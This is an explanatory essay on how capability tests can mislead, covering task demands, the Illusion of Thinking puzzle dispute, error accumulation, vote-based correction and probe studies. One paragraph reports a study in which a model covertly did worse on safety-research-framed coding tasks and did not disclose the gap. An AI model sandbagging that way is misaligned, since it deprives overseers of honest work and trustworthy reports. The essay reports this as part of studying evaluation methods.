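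A test may also require more than the skill it is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*, call these extra requirements task demands. They tested models on the same material in more and less demanding ways. For example, a grammar test can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, but the model must then understand a question about sentences. A less demanding test compares the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Models did better when the demands were lower, and the difference was greatest for smaller models and those with less training.

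When a larger model seems to have gained a skill, it may partly have become better at handling the test. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to sentences is less demanding, but it also needs controls, since a sentence can be more probable because its words are common.

### The Illusion of Thinking

A dispute that began in June 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

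- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap the red and blue checkers in a row by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing:** take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

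The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight discs. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the solution method for Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

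Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were at fault. The most serious objection was that some of the river crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across, yet the experiment counted the models' attempts at these puzzles as failures. A model will fail an impossible puzzle whether or not it has the skill, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the failure is no evidence about the skill.

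This criticism held up, and the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves out the larger crossings, though it notes that accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only solvable versions. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs in a two-person boat, so the early collapse was not common to all reasoning models. It also solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs in a four-person boat. Four or five pairs in a three-person boat were the hardest.

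The success with 100 pairs shows that a model can write a long, regular answer correctly, but it is weak evidence of planning. Two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeating this until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Nobody is ever separated from their agent, so the difficult rule never matters.

### Was the answer too long?

Lawsen's other main objection concerned length. To move *n* discs in the Tower of Hanoi, one moves the *n* − 1 smaller discs out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves, then M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1. One disc takes one move, so *n* discs take 2^*n* − 1. Lawsen estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens to write each move:

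| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000 tokens, so they could not solve puzzles with 13 discs or more. This part of the criticism also held up, and the revised paper stops at 12 discs. But Lawsen accepts that the limit can't explain a collapse at eight discs, and suggests instead that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Some models had written that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long.

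A model that stopped for this reason would leave a correct but incomplete list. Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves instead, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight discs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently at about eight discs.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. So a model that can't list 32,767 moves may still be able to state the method that generates them. Shojaee and colleagues answer that standard programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so a model could recall one without understanding it. A tester could check this by starting with the discs scattered over all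 three pegs, because the standard program doesn't work from that position.

### Small errors that add up

The best explanation of the collapse at eight discs may be that models make occasional slips, and a long answer gives them more chances to slip. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested this with ten discs, giving the model a rule for choosing which one to move. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, and the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. The model hardly had to plan, yet accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased.

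Raju and Netrapalli propose that small errors in attention accumulate until the model picks a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When there are two such directions, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

Suppose *r* is 0.0001, an invented value, and *c* is the number of moves. Accuracy is then almost 100% for five discs, 92% for six, 46% for seven, 14% for eight and 1% for ten. The model works the same way throughout, but each extra disc doubles the length of the answer, so errors that build up gradually look like a sudden collapse.

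The formula fitted the Hanoi results and most of the results on seven other tasks. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. It did fit when the model had to follow one method. This is good evidence that errors accumulate, but it doesn't prove that the errors come from attention, since a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth curves.

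If slips are the problem, correcting them should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that completed a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. It asked for each move in a fresh prompt and repeated the request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one tempting wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

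*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 96 million moves, so a million moves have about a 99% chance of all being right. Without voting, the same model would probably make a mistake within the first hundred moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also divided the task but had no way to correct a wrong move. Meyerson and colleagues' result should be credited to the whole system, because its designers decided how to divide the puzzle and check each step.

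Newer models still struggled with long tasks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided a collapse at its fourth Tower of Hanoi level. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that leading models' accuracy on a different long task rose from 1% to 88% when they could run code.

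Shojaee and colleagues object to letting a model use tools because a system can use a tool without understanding the problem. Their experiment is a useful measure of how reliably a model carries out a long procedure unaided, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model understands the procedure. A person who had to dictate 1,023 moves without a puzzle in front of her would probably make a mistake too, and few people would conclude that she didn't understand the method.

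### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model's answer to a short, fair question can also understate what information the model has available. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared models' answers with what probes could read from their activations. It used six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights, and the assistants developers had made from them by further training.

One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". There were 748 pairs of one true and one false statement. Laubrock scored each answer by how strongly the model preferred "True" to "False". The table converts the study's results into the chance that a true statement scored higher than a false one, so guessing would give 50%:

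| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Answers after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 100% | 27% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The OLMo and Apertus base models answered "False" to almost everything. This tendency alone can't explain the 27%, because it would lower the scores of true and false statements equally. The Apertus base model usually gave the false statement the higher score.

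Laubrock concludes that the models represented the right answer but failed to use it. The probe scores are weaker evidence for this than they look. Laubrock trained these probes only on negated statements, which are true exactly when the city and country don't belong together. A probe could therefore score 100% by detecting whether they belong together and reversing the result, even if the model had ignored "not". In fact, probes trained on statements without "not" usually ranked the negated ones the wrong way round in both models. The results do show that the models had the geographical information, such as where Bokaro is, but failed to combine it with "not" in their answers.

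In another experiment, Laubrock copied activations from the trained Apertus model into the base model, halfway through the network and only at the words after the statement. The base model then ranked nearly all the statements correctly. Its later layers could evidently turn suitable activations into the right answer, although the trained model had produced those activations.

The other main task was to say whether a person or an AI had written a German text. On newspaper articles, a typical probe ranked about 97% of pairs correctly, while the trained Qwen3 model's answers ranked 24% correctly. Simple word counts worked as well as the probes, so the clues were easy to find in the text.

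Laubrock then trained the OLMo 2 base model on general conversations plus about 2,000 news texts labelled as human or AI. Its score on newspaper articles from another source rose to 94%, compared with 48% when the labels were random, so a little training had brought out a skill at classifying news. But training with the correct labels reduced its score on private chat messages to 34%, because the features that mark AI writing in news are misleading in chats.

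Larger models may not have the same problems, but a pilot study suggests that their answers can hide information too. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised at most 14% of its own chat messages as AI-written, but its confidence ratings ranked 69% to 90% of human–AI pairs correctly, depending on the prompt. A tester who looked only at its verdicts would wrongly conclude that it couldn't tell human and AI messages apart.

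The stated purpose of a task can also affect how well a model does it. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when instructions framed coding work as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it had done worse work on the safety tasks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

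### Before concluding that it cannot

A tester who wants to say that a model cannot do something, and not just that it didn't, needs to show several things:

- The task is possible under the test's own limits. A known solution to each puzzle, short enough for the model to write out, would establish this.
- The model was trying to do the task, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, and could handle the question's wording and the answer format.
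- The failure persists after serious elicitation, including different framings of the task's purpose.
- Performance gets worse as the skill becomes harder to apply, even when the answer stays the same length.
- The number of attempts is large enough to rule out a success rate that would matter.

Shojaee and colleagues used 25 attempts for each puzzle size. A model that succeeds 11% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing 25 times in a row. To rule out the 1% success rate from the earlier example, a tester would need about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to that model, on that kind of problem, with the help it received.
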